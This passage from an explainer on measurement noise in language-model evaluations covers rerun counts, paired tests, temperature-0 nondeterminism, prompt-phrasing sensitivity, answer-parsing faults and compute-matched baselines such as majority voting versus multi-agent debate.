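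data variance of the difference = 2D(1 − r)

prediction variance of the difference = 2P

and the ratio of prediction to data variance rises from P/D to (P/D)/(1 − r). Starting from the 0.34 of Zhou and colleagues' median model, it changes like this:

| Correlation between the methods' chances | Prediction variance ÷ data variance, for the difference | Most that reruns can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
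| 0 | 0.34 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 6.8 | 64% |

With a correlation of 0.9, rerunning can halve the interval for the gap but barely changes the interval for either score. Under the same assumptions, rerunning HumanEval at a score of 50% lowers the gap needed for significance from 6.2 points to 3.0, which is within Wang's range.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, but it is plausible for similar prompts. Zhou and colleagues state that their design can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 points between their two prompts. That figure and their median variances imply a correlation above 0.9. Their prompts differed only in how detailed the instructions were. The items that are hard with a direct question may be quite different from those that are hard with a tree search, which would lower the correlation and make reruns less useful.

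The next table shows the smallest true gap between two methods that a paired test would detect with 80% power. The calculations are for methods that both score about 80%, with the same ratio of 0.34 and correlation of 0.9.

| Runs of each method | 164 items | 500 items | 1,319 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

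Three runs give most of the benefit of repeating the test. Under these assumptions, no number of runs would be enough to detect a two-point gain on HumanEval, at least for a claim about new problems.

A difference that appears only after heavy averaging may also not matter much in practice. In an example from Wang, one model answers every true-or-false question correctly with probability 60% and another with probability 61%. Enough reruns will show that the second is better. But a majority vote over enough answers to each question would bring both to 100%, so anyone who can collect that many answers has no reason to prefer either model.

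### Counting reruns as new items

Ten runs of 500 items produce 5,000 marks, but using *n* = 5,000 in the formula for the standard error is wrong if the result is meant to apply to new items, because the ten marks on each item share its difficulty. If two methods each give the same answers in every run, and their disagreements split 40 to 28, as in the earlier example, one run gives z = 1.46. Counting ten identical runs as separate evidence turns the split into 400 to 280, which raises z to 4.6 and lowers the p-value to about 0.000004, even though the reruns added no information.

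Zhou and colleagues calculated what the mistake does to intervals. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on their 99 problems with the detailed prompt.

| How they calculated the 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|
| 495 marks treated as separate items | 8.6 points |
| For new problems, resampling whole problems | 17.8 |
| For these 99 problems, from prediction noise alone | 4.1 |

The pooled interval is too narrow for estimating the score on new problems and too wide for estimating it on the existing ones. Marks from repeated runs of one problem are correlated, like those for questions about one passage, so the rule for grouped questions applies. With five runs and the median correlation of 0.74 between marks on the same problem, the error for new problems grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.74), or about 2. In simulations, the pooled 95% interval contained the true score for new problems only 60% to 72% of the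 time.

Using the standard deviation across runs as the error bar leaves out data noise. In the same simulations, intervals based only on prediction noise contained the true score for new problems 12% to 48% of the time. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for publishing intervals that leave out data noise.

The correct calculation averages each item's marks over the runs, subtracts one method's averages from the other's, and computes the standard error from the *n* differences. Any run-to-run variation that remains after averaging adds to the spread of those differences, so the standard error covers both kinds of noise.

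Item-level marks also give a much better estimate of the prediction noise. For an item solved in a share *s* of R runs, the estimated variance is s(1 − s) × R/(R − 1), and the average over all items is the prediction variance. The data variance is the variance of the items' shares minus 1/R of the prediction variance. In one of Wang's examples, with 100 coin-toss questions and five runs, the prediction variance is typically wrong by about 70% when calculated from the five total scores and by about 3% when calculated item by item.

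Hochlehnert and colleagues ran MATH500 with three seeds per model. For a group of closely related models scoring 84% to 88%, the standard deviations range from 0.1 to 1.9 points. The models are unlikely to differ that much in consistency, and three scores per model are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

### Choosing the number of runs

When the number of model calls is fixed and enough test items are available, running each item once gives the most precise score. If each method gets B calls and each item is run R times, the number of items *n* is B/R, and the variance of the score is (R × data variance + prediction variance)/B, which is smallest when R = 1. The same is true when comparing methods. In the example with scores near 80%, the smallest detectable gap is 2.5 points with one pass over GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 2.8 points with three passes over a sample of 500,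 which take more calls.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to spend an evaluation budget on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as choosing, for each budget, whether to add questions, prompt wordings or repeats. Asking each question once worked until the questions ran out, after which a larger budget didn't reduce the error.

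Once every item is in use, reruns are the only way to reduce the error without changing the prompt or writing new items. The error after R runs is √(1 + ratio/R) times its minimum, where the ratio is prediction variance divided by data variance. To get within 10% of that minimum, the number of runs must be about five times the ratio. That means two runs for the single score of Zhou and colleagues' median model and about 16 for the comparison with a ratio of 3.4.

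Benchmark builders can also write new items. If a new item costs *c* times as much as one run of it, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per item is √(ratio × c). At their ratio of 0.34, five runs are best only when an item costs about 73 times as much as a run. In a comparison of two methods with a ratio of 3.4, five runs are best when an item costs about seven times as much as running both methods on it once.

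All of this requires an estimate of the ratio, which a single run can't provide. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs. When they estimated the ratio from such a pilot on half of their problems and compared it with the other half, the typical error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large compared with a median of 0.34. A pilot can therefore distinguish a test that needs two runs from one that needs twenty, but it can't make much finer distinctions.

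For a claim about one fixed set of items, only prediction noise matters. If single runs of two methods on AIME each have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between one run of each has a variance of 72. By the power formula, detecting a gap of δ points then takes 7.85 × 72/δ² runs of each method, which is 23 runs for a gap of five points and 51 for a gap of one problem (3.3 points). Abdin and colleagues' 50 to 64 runs are about right for that purpose, but even thousands of runs would not reduce the data noise of a 30-item test.

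Runs can be divided unevenly among the items. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a small pilot, followed by extra runs for each item in proportion to the standard deviation of its marks. An item with a 50% chance of a correct answer then gets five extra runs for every three given to an item with a 90% chance. A pilot of only two runs is too small, because an item with a 70% chance gets the same mark both times in 58% of cases, and it would then appear to have no variation and get no further runs.

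In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) split 1,100 answers per system between new tasks and repeats on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and used the disagreements between repeats to narrow the interval. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 systems, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses a program that keeps sampling items whose results are still uncertain and stops on the others, rather than repeating every item a fixed number of times. In a test planned as ten runs of 200 items, this cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% across nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. The program stops sampling when an estimate is precise or stable enough, regardless of which method is ahead. A researcher who instead reran two methods until the gap between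 them became significant would get false positives far more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

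## What does fixing the temperature control, and what does it leave open?

Researchers fix the temperature, often at 0, so that others can repeat a run exactly, one run is enough, and no method gets a more favourable setting than another. ReAct used temperature 0 for its results, and AFlow used it for its main results. All three reasons are partly sound, but fixing the temperature helps with each less than people tend to expect.

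### Why temperature 0 still gives different texts

At temperature 0, two runs of the same prompt give the same text if the model scores every possible next token identically in both, but the scores can differ slightly between runs.

Computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1234, which it again rounds to 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

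The order in which numbers are added can change with the *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together, because the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab gave this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. The company argued that this does not happen when a language model runs, and it got exactly the same result every time when it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU.

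A difference in the last digit changes which token is chosen only when the top two tokens are almost tied. But once a different token is chosen, the model continues from a different text, and everything that follows can change. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In total there were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

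Expert routing is another possible cause of the variation. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If these have limited capacity, tokens from different users may compete for places in them. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) lists this among several unproven explanations for why ChatGPT's programs varied at temperature 0. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its 1,000 replies became identical once Thinking Machines Lab had made the arithmetic independent of batch size. So routing added no randomness of its own there, although a commercial provider's software may work differently.

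Providers can also change their hardware or software between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even though they averaged over several seeds. Part of this difference is due to chance. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by about 4 points even on identical machines.

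### How far scores move at temperature 0

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models from 2023 and 2024 ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs were 5 to 15 points apart. The table shows three of GPT-4o's results from runs with solved examples in the prompt.

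| Task | Questions | Median score | Right in all ten runs | Right in at least one run | Same answer in all ten | Same text in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 250 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| European history | 165 | 81.5% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 69.0% | 44.0% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

On logical deduction, the wording varied but the answers stayed the same. On college mathematics, 44 of the 100 questions were right in some runs and wrong in others. Some of these changes may come from the marking, since Atil and colleagues extracted the answers with many hard-coded rules. They also found that longer outputs were less stable, perhaps because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. When they ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, it gave the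 same output every time.

Reasoning models write much longer texts, and their results can still vary when the temperature is fixed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) changed only the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. At temperature 0, the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

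Prompting methods that call the model many times face the same problem, because one changed reply can alter every later call. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three such methods (Fleet of Agents, ReAct and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts) on Game of 24, college science problems and sonnet writing, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Two of the nine pairs of method and task can't show whether temperature affects the spread of scores, because Fleet of Agents always got full marks for its sonnets and ReAct always got zero. In the other seven, the middle half of the scores was spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely.

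This rules out random sampling of tokens as the cause of most of the variation in these methods, though it could still cause some of it. With 30 runs at each temperature, the number used in most of the study, a test for unequal spread would miss a one-third reduction about half the time. The experiment also didn't identify what causes the rest of the variation. Potamitis and colleagues suggest batching, expert routing, other infrastructure effects and random choices within the methods, which the model's temperature doesn't affect.

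### What exact repetition costs

Software can avoid the batch-size problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this wastes some of the hardware's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies with a small Qwen model in 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. Generation took 34% longer on average in deterministic mode, with most slowdowns between 25% and 45%. As of September 2025, deterministic mode didn't yet work for mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for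 debugging and reproducibility.

Yuan and colleagues instead reduce the rounding. Their software stores a model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which makes near-ties much less likely to flip. They compared number formats across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and outputs diverged far less at 32 bits than in the usual 16-bit format.

SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0. It computes noise from a seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling, except that the same seed always gives the same text. So people who run a model on their own machines no longer need temperature 0 for exact repetition. Users of commercial services depend on the provider for this, and according to Potatmitis and colleagues, most providers either offer no seed or don't guarantee the same output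 after their infrastructure changes.

Repeating a run exactly also repeats its luck. If a method scores 2 points above its average with one seed, it will do so every time anyone uses that seed on the same system. Deterministic serving adds about a third to the running time and a second independent run doubles it, but only the independent run gives any information about how lucky the first one was.

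### Does a lower temperature make a score more precise?

If each method gave the same answers every time, prediction noise would disappear, but one run could still mislead because of data noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise, because this can turn noise that averaging over runs would remove into data noise that remains.

In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, for a total of 1/4.

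At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so any chance of a correct answer above 50% becomes 100% and any chance below 50% becomes 0%. The average score is still 50%, and the prediction variance falls to zero. But half of the items now have a chance of 100% and half have a chance of 0%, so the data variance triples to 1/4. On a test of 100 items, the standard error for new items changes as follows.

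| Runs averaged | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 5.0 |

Temperature makes no difference to the precision of a score from one run. With more than one run, temperature 1 gives better precision, because at temperature 0 every run gives the same marks.

The tripling depends on how the chances are distributed. If the average score stays the same, turning all the prediction noise into data noise multiplies the data variance by 1 plus the ratio of prediction to data variance. That ratio is 2 in Miller's example, hence the tripling. Zhou and colleagues tested models on LeetCode problems at a temperature of 0.3, which is already low. The ratio for their median model was 0.34, so the data variance would rise by only about a third.

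Changing the temperature often changes the average score. In Miller's other example, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 33% to 100%. With the same model and prompt, the average score is 66.7% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, because the right answer is the more likely one on three quarters of the questions.

If the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This removes the prediction noise with a single call and leaves the data variance at 1/12. It doesn't work for chain of thought, where the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so Miller recommends averaging several runs at the normal temperature instead.

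Miller's argument is about the precision of one score and may not hold for the gap between two methods. Suppose two prompts give the model the same chance of answering each question in the first example correctly. At temperature 1, single runs of the two prompts would differ on a third of the questions by luck alone, and the gap on 100 items would have a standard error of 5.8 points. At temperature 0, the runs would match on every question, and the gap would correctly be zero. A low temperature can therefore make a comparison more precise when the prompts are very similar and each is run once.

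CRUXEval has mostly data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and mostly prediction noise at 0.8, but Sida Wang found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the total noise in the gaps between models was about the same at both. So with one run per model, using the lower temperature didn't reduce the noise, and with many runs the higher temperature was better because averaging could remove more of its noise. Wang notes that chain-of-thought answers didn't fit this pattern at low temperature. These comparisons were also between different models. Two prompts for the same model probably have more closely related chances of answering each question correctly.

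The CRUXEval results also seem to conflict with the sweep by Potatmitis and colleagues, where a lower temperature didn't reduce the variation between runs. This may be because CRUXEval answers are short, so small numerical differences have few chances to change them, while a tree search can make hundreds of calls on one puzzle.

Getting the same output on every run can also make an answer look more certain than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that temperature 0 gives a single output even when the model's probabilities are spread over many tokens. In a long chain of thought, an early choice can then lead the model to an answer it would seldom reach by sampling.

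### One temperature for every method

Using the same temperature for every method can be unfair to those that depend on random variation, such as self-consistency. Suppose each sampled chain of thought has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer to a true-or-false question. A majority vote among five independent chains is right 68% of the time. At temperature 0 the five chains are the same, apart from numerical accidents, so the vote gives the same answer as one chain but takes five times the computation.

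AFlow's main comparison may have had this problem. If its self-consistency baseline also ran at temperature 0, voting could hardly have helped the baseline. It would also have done little for any workflow in the AFlow search that voted over repeated answers to one prompt, so it isn't obvious whether the setting hurt the baseline or AFlow more.

Methods that generate many attempts and check them also need variety. In an example from Wang's paper, model A has a 10% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B's average score is higher, 50% against 10%. But with a reliable checker and enough attempts, A would solve every question, while B would still solve only half.

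Even without voting or checking, the shared temperature can determine which method scores higher. For example, on 100 true-or-false questions with one-token answers, prompt A might give the model a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, while prompt B gives it a 90% chance on 80 questions and a 40% chance on the other 20.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at temperature 1 | 55 | 80 |
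| Score at temperature 0 | 100 | 80 |

Both results are valid. The score at temperature 1 measures the average chance of a right answer, while the score at temperature 0 measures how often the right answer is the more likely one.

The numbers in that example are extreme, and the measured effects of temperature are often small. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on MMLU performance, although at 1.5 models performed poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval. The 2023 study of ChatGPT's programs found similar test pass rates at 0, 0.5 and 1, and average scores changed only slightly in the sweep by Potatmitis and colleagues.

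Hochlehnert and colleagues found much larger effects for their small reasoning models, whose accuracy varied by up to 15 points across eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Changing *top-p*, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, shifted accuracy by up to 8 points. Luck again accounts for part of the range on their smallest tests. With a standard deviation of 6 points per run, eleven ten-run averages would typically span about 6 points even if temperature had no effect, which is still well below 15.

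They therefore recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then using the chosen values for every task. The same reasoning applies to prompting methods. Self-consistency, for example, depends on sampling at a nonzero temperature, so running it at temperature 0 does not test the method as it was proposed.

The objection to tuning temperature is that it gives researchers another choice to exploit. Suppose temperature has no effect, and a researcher tries eleven settings on AIME and reports the best score. That score will be about 3 points too high on average with ten runs per setting, and more than 9 points too high with one. The score of a baseline left at its default temperature isn't inflated in this way. *Hidden Measurement Error* argues more generally that unreported configuration choices let developers improve a benchmark score without improving the model, though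 temperature mattered very little in its data on safety ratings.

The objection is sound when the temperature is tuned on the test items or only for the new method. Neither problem arises if every method gets the same list of temperatures to try and the choice is made on separate items. There must be enough of those items to distinguish between temperatures. AFlow sets aside a fifth of HumanEval for its search, which is only 33 problems. At a score of 80%, the gap between two temperatures would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the choice would be close to random. Pooling several benchmarks to choose one temperature per method works better, and it fits the advice to keep the setting fixed across tasks. A paper can also report the scores at one shared temperature to show how much of the lead depends on tuning.

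### Models that don't accept a temperature

Users can't always choose a model's sampling settings. Zhou and colleagues planned to use a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9 when they collected their data in March and April 2026. OpenAI's o4-mini didn't allow them to set either one, and Anthropic's interface for Claude rejected requests that contained both, so they set only the temperature for Claude. They left o4-mini out of their pooled estimates of noise, partly because they couldn't tell how random its sampling was.

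Being unable to set the temperature is a bigger obstacle for comparing models than for comparing prompting methods. Two prompts sent to o4-mini run under the same hidden settings, as long as the provider doesn't change them between tests. But researchers can't raise the temperature for a method that needs more variety, or lower it for one that needs less.

Some reasoning models let the user set the reasoning effort instead of the temperature. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three of them ten times each at low, medium and high effort. More effort produced more tokens but didn't reduce the variation between runs.

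When researchers can't set the temperature, they can still repeat runs to see how much the results vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5, which didn't accept a temperature setting, to write tests for 43 software requirements, and ran the same prompt three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but for ten requirements the number of valid tests changed from run to run, which the overall rate doesn't show.

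## Could wording, answer extraction, extra computation or selection explain the gap?

Repeating a run averages out luck, but it also repeats every decision the researchers made about how to run the test. If they phrased the baseline's prompt badly, or their marking program can't read some of the baseline's answers, the same fault lowers its score every time. Adding items and runs reduces *noise*, which changes from one repetition to the next, but not *systematic error* like this, so a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

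Suppose a baseline answers 80% of questions correctly, but the marking program misses some right answers and scores it at 77%. The 95% interval would include the true 80% on 100 items (about 69% to 85%) but not on 5,000 (75.8% to 78.2%). On the 5,000 items, a rival method that was equally accurate but marked correctly would lead by three points, with a very small p-value.

### One method, many phrasings

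Every test of chain of thought tests a particular wording, such as "Let's think step by step". In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that a single model's accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between formats. That is the most extreme case, from models that are now old, but much smaller effects could reverse a three-point lead.

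Suppose researchers ask *n* items with W phrasings of a method and run each combination R times. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, the variance of the average score is

item variance/n + phrasing variance/W + item-by-phrasing variance/(nW) + run variance/(nWR)

The item-by-phrasing term covers phrasings that help on some items and hurt on others. Every term except the phrasing variance is divided by *n*, so with a single phrasing, adding items to the test doesn't reduce that variance.

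If a method's score varies between phrasings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and two methods each use one phrasing, the gap between their scores has a standard error of at least √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. Even with unlimited test items, the true gap would have to be about 8 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. The required gap falls to 3.5 points with five phrasings of each method, and to 2.5 with ten.

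Messing demonstrated the problem on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three language models judged the same pairs of answers, each using five phrasings of the judging prompt. Messing calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one phrasing, then checked how often these intervals contained the average over all 15 combinations. The intervals were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the wrong number. Much of this error comes from the choice of judge, which doesn't affect benchmarks with an answer key.

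On 200 MMLU questions, which have an answer key, four phrasings scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and phrasing accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth phrasing, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the answer format. Many of the replies to it were cut off, and counting those as wrong would have raised phrasing's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

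Recent models are still sensitive to wording, as Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *Brittlebench* (2026). They altered benchmark questions in ways that shouldn't change the answer. The table shows how many points some of the models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters before or after the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
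|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of these changes, paraphrasing is the closest to two researchers writing the same prompt in their own words, and it lowered scores by about a point or less for most models, with GPT-5 the exception. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some reordering would happen anyway, because each score came from one run and the ranking changes if just two closely matched models swap places.

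Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open-weight models' marks to these changes. This figure and Messing's 2.7% can both hold, because Romanou and colleagues' figure is about individual marks that flip between right and wrong, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If a model answered every question correctly under half of the phrasings and incorrectly under the other half, phrasing would explain all of the variance in the marks, yet each phrasing could still score 50%. Romanou and colleagues' figure also includes ordinary prediction noise, so they describe it as an upper bound.

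A change in wording matters to a comparison only if it affects one method more than the other. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain of thought on questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces. These changes lowered the score by 2.79 points without chain of thought and 2.38 points with it, so the gap between the methods moved by only 0.41 points. Both methods received the same altered questions, whereas rewording an instruction that only one method uses would move the gap by the full amount that it changes that method's score.

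Separating the effect of phrasing from luck requires several runs of each phrasing. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with 100 replies to each of ten prompts. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in their number. Their figures imply that, with one model and a single reply to each prompt, luck would account for about 69% of the variance in the number of ideas and 18% of the variance in originality. Those percentages probably don't carry over to mathematics or code, but the same design would work there.

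Five runs that each use a different phrasing take as many calls as five runs with the same phrasing, and they average out variation between phrasings as well as between runs. The phrasings must express the same method, however. Messing's rule is to hold constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring. Under that rule, "Work through the problem before answering" would count as another phrasing of chain of thought, but "Reply with the answer only" would not. Researchers should write the phrasings for every method, including the baseline, before they see any scores.

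Suppose method A leads method B by 3, 1, −1, 4 and 2 points with five pairs of phrasings on the same items. The average lead is 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 and a standard error of 1.9/√5 = 0.86. Five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, and runs from −0.6 to 4.2. A paper that had tried only the fourth pair would have reported a four-point gain. An interval for new items as well as new phrasings would also have to include the variance from the items.

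Averaging over phrasings doesn't help if every baseline phrasing lacks something that the new method's prompt contains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in a test of Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. The task was to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step pointed out any that were missing.

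| Test | One call | After self-correction (seven calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 44.0% of concepts | 67.0% |
| Rerun with the same prompts | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Rerun with a clearer first prompt | 81.8% | 75.1% |

Adding one sentence that asked for all the concepts improved the results more than self-correction did, and self-correction made the results worse when the prompt already included that sentence. Huang and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the prompts for both sides of a comparison.

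### Right answers that the marking program misses

A marking program has to find the answer in a reply before checking it. If the program looks for "The answer is" and the model writes "So 9 apples are left", a correct answer counts as wrong. A new method whose prompt ends with a strict format instruction will lose few correct answers this way, while a baseline without one may lose many.

In their 30-run test of ten prompting methods, Potatmitis and colleagues clarified the prompts, repaired the parsers (the programs that extract answers), and reran the methods on the same small model.

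| Method | Before repair | After repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10.6 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Self-consistency | 22.8 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Reflexion | 28.2 | 41.1 | 12.9 |
| Chain of thought | 27.6 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 40.7 | 50.6 | 9.9 |
| ReAct | 29.5 | 39.1 | 9.6 |
| Fleet of Agents | 45.8 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 33.6 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 12.7 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
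| Reasoning via Planning | 36.7 | 40.3 | 3.6 |

After Potatmitis and colleagues repaired the prompts and parsers, every method improved. The direct question gained most, followed by self-consistency. Reasoning via Planning led self-consistency by 13.9 points before the repair and trailed it by 0.7 afterwards. The top two methods stayed the same, but the lead of breadth-first Tree of Thoughts over the direct question fell from 30 points to 19. A new method may therefore beat a baseline because the baseline's answers were badly parsed. The prompts and parsers changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

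The repair didn't make the scores more consistent between runs. The paper describes the widths of the confidence intervals as essentially unchanged, but eight of the ten are slightly wider. This may be because many scores moved away from zero, where they have little room to vary. Before the repair, the direct question had a narrow interval, from 10% to 12%, even though its score was about 20 points below what the method could achieve, and extra runs would not have revealed the fault.

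Much smaller faults could explain a typical published gain. If the parser can't read 5% of the baseline's replies and 1% of the new method's, and 80% of the unreadable replies in each group are correct, the new method gets a false lead of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points.

Extraction faults can also lower a new method's score. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Because the agents often quote each other before they conclude, a parser that takes the first answer in a reply may grade the wrong one. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, avoided this by taking the last answer stated. They also found that long debates overflowed the *context window*, the amount of text a model can handle at once, without any error message. After they fixed the overflow, debate went from 1.8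 points behind a majority vote to about level with it.

Researchers can find many of these faults by counting how many of each method's replies have no readable answer and reading a sample of the failures. If they saved the replies, they can fix the parser and rescore them without calling the model again.

### Giving the baseline the same computation

A method that calls the model 20 times should be compared with a baseline that can also make 20 calls. For questions with short answers, the natural choice is self-consistency, a majority vote over 20 chains of thought. Without such a *compute-matched* comparison, readers can't tell whether a gain comes from the extra calls or from how the method uses them.

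Multi-agent debate is the best-studied case. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and tested it on 100 GSM8K problems against baselines that included a vote over three responses. Huang and colleagues reran it with three agents and the same prompt on all 1,319 test problems, where a single response scored 76.7%.

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (not applicable) | 82.5% |
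| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate with nine responses scored half a point higher than the three-response vote but 5.2 points, or about 69 problems, lower than the nine-response vote. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a gap of about 1.8 points would be statistically significant here.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, extended this comparison to more methods and five benchmarks, with about 20 calls per question. Debate used 18 calls (six agents for three rounds) and Reflexion used 19 (ten attempts and nine reflections). The vote beat both on every benchmark except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a lead of a few points on any one benchmark could be luck, but they found similar results with several other models.

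They suggest that debate wastes some of its computation because the agents influence one another. They found that GPT-3.5's answers became less varied with every round of debate, so later answers added less information. Voting uses independent answers, so extra ones keep helping on questions that the model usually gets right, but they make the result worse on questions where a wrong answer is the most common one.

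Ferreira and colleagues ran a larger test with 23 open-weight models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (five-option questions) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

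Debate beat a single answer by four points on average, but it was no better than the vote. Debate and the vote differed significantly only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher (p = 0.011). That p-value comes from comparing models, which all answered the same 100 problems per task, so it doesn't account for the choice of problems.

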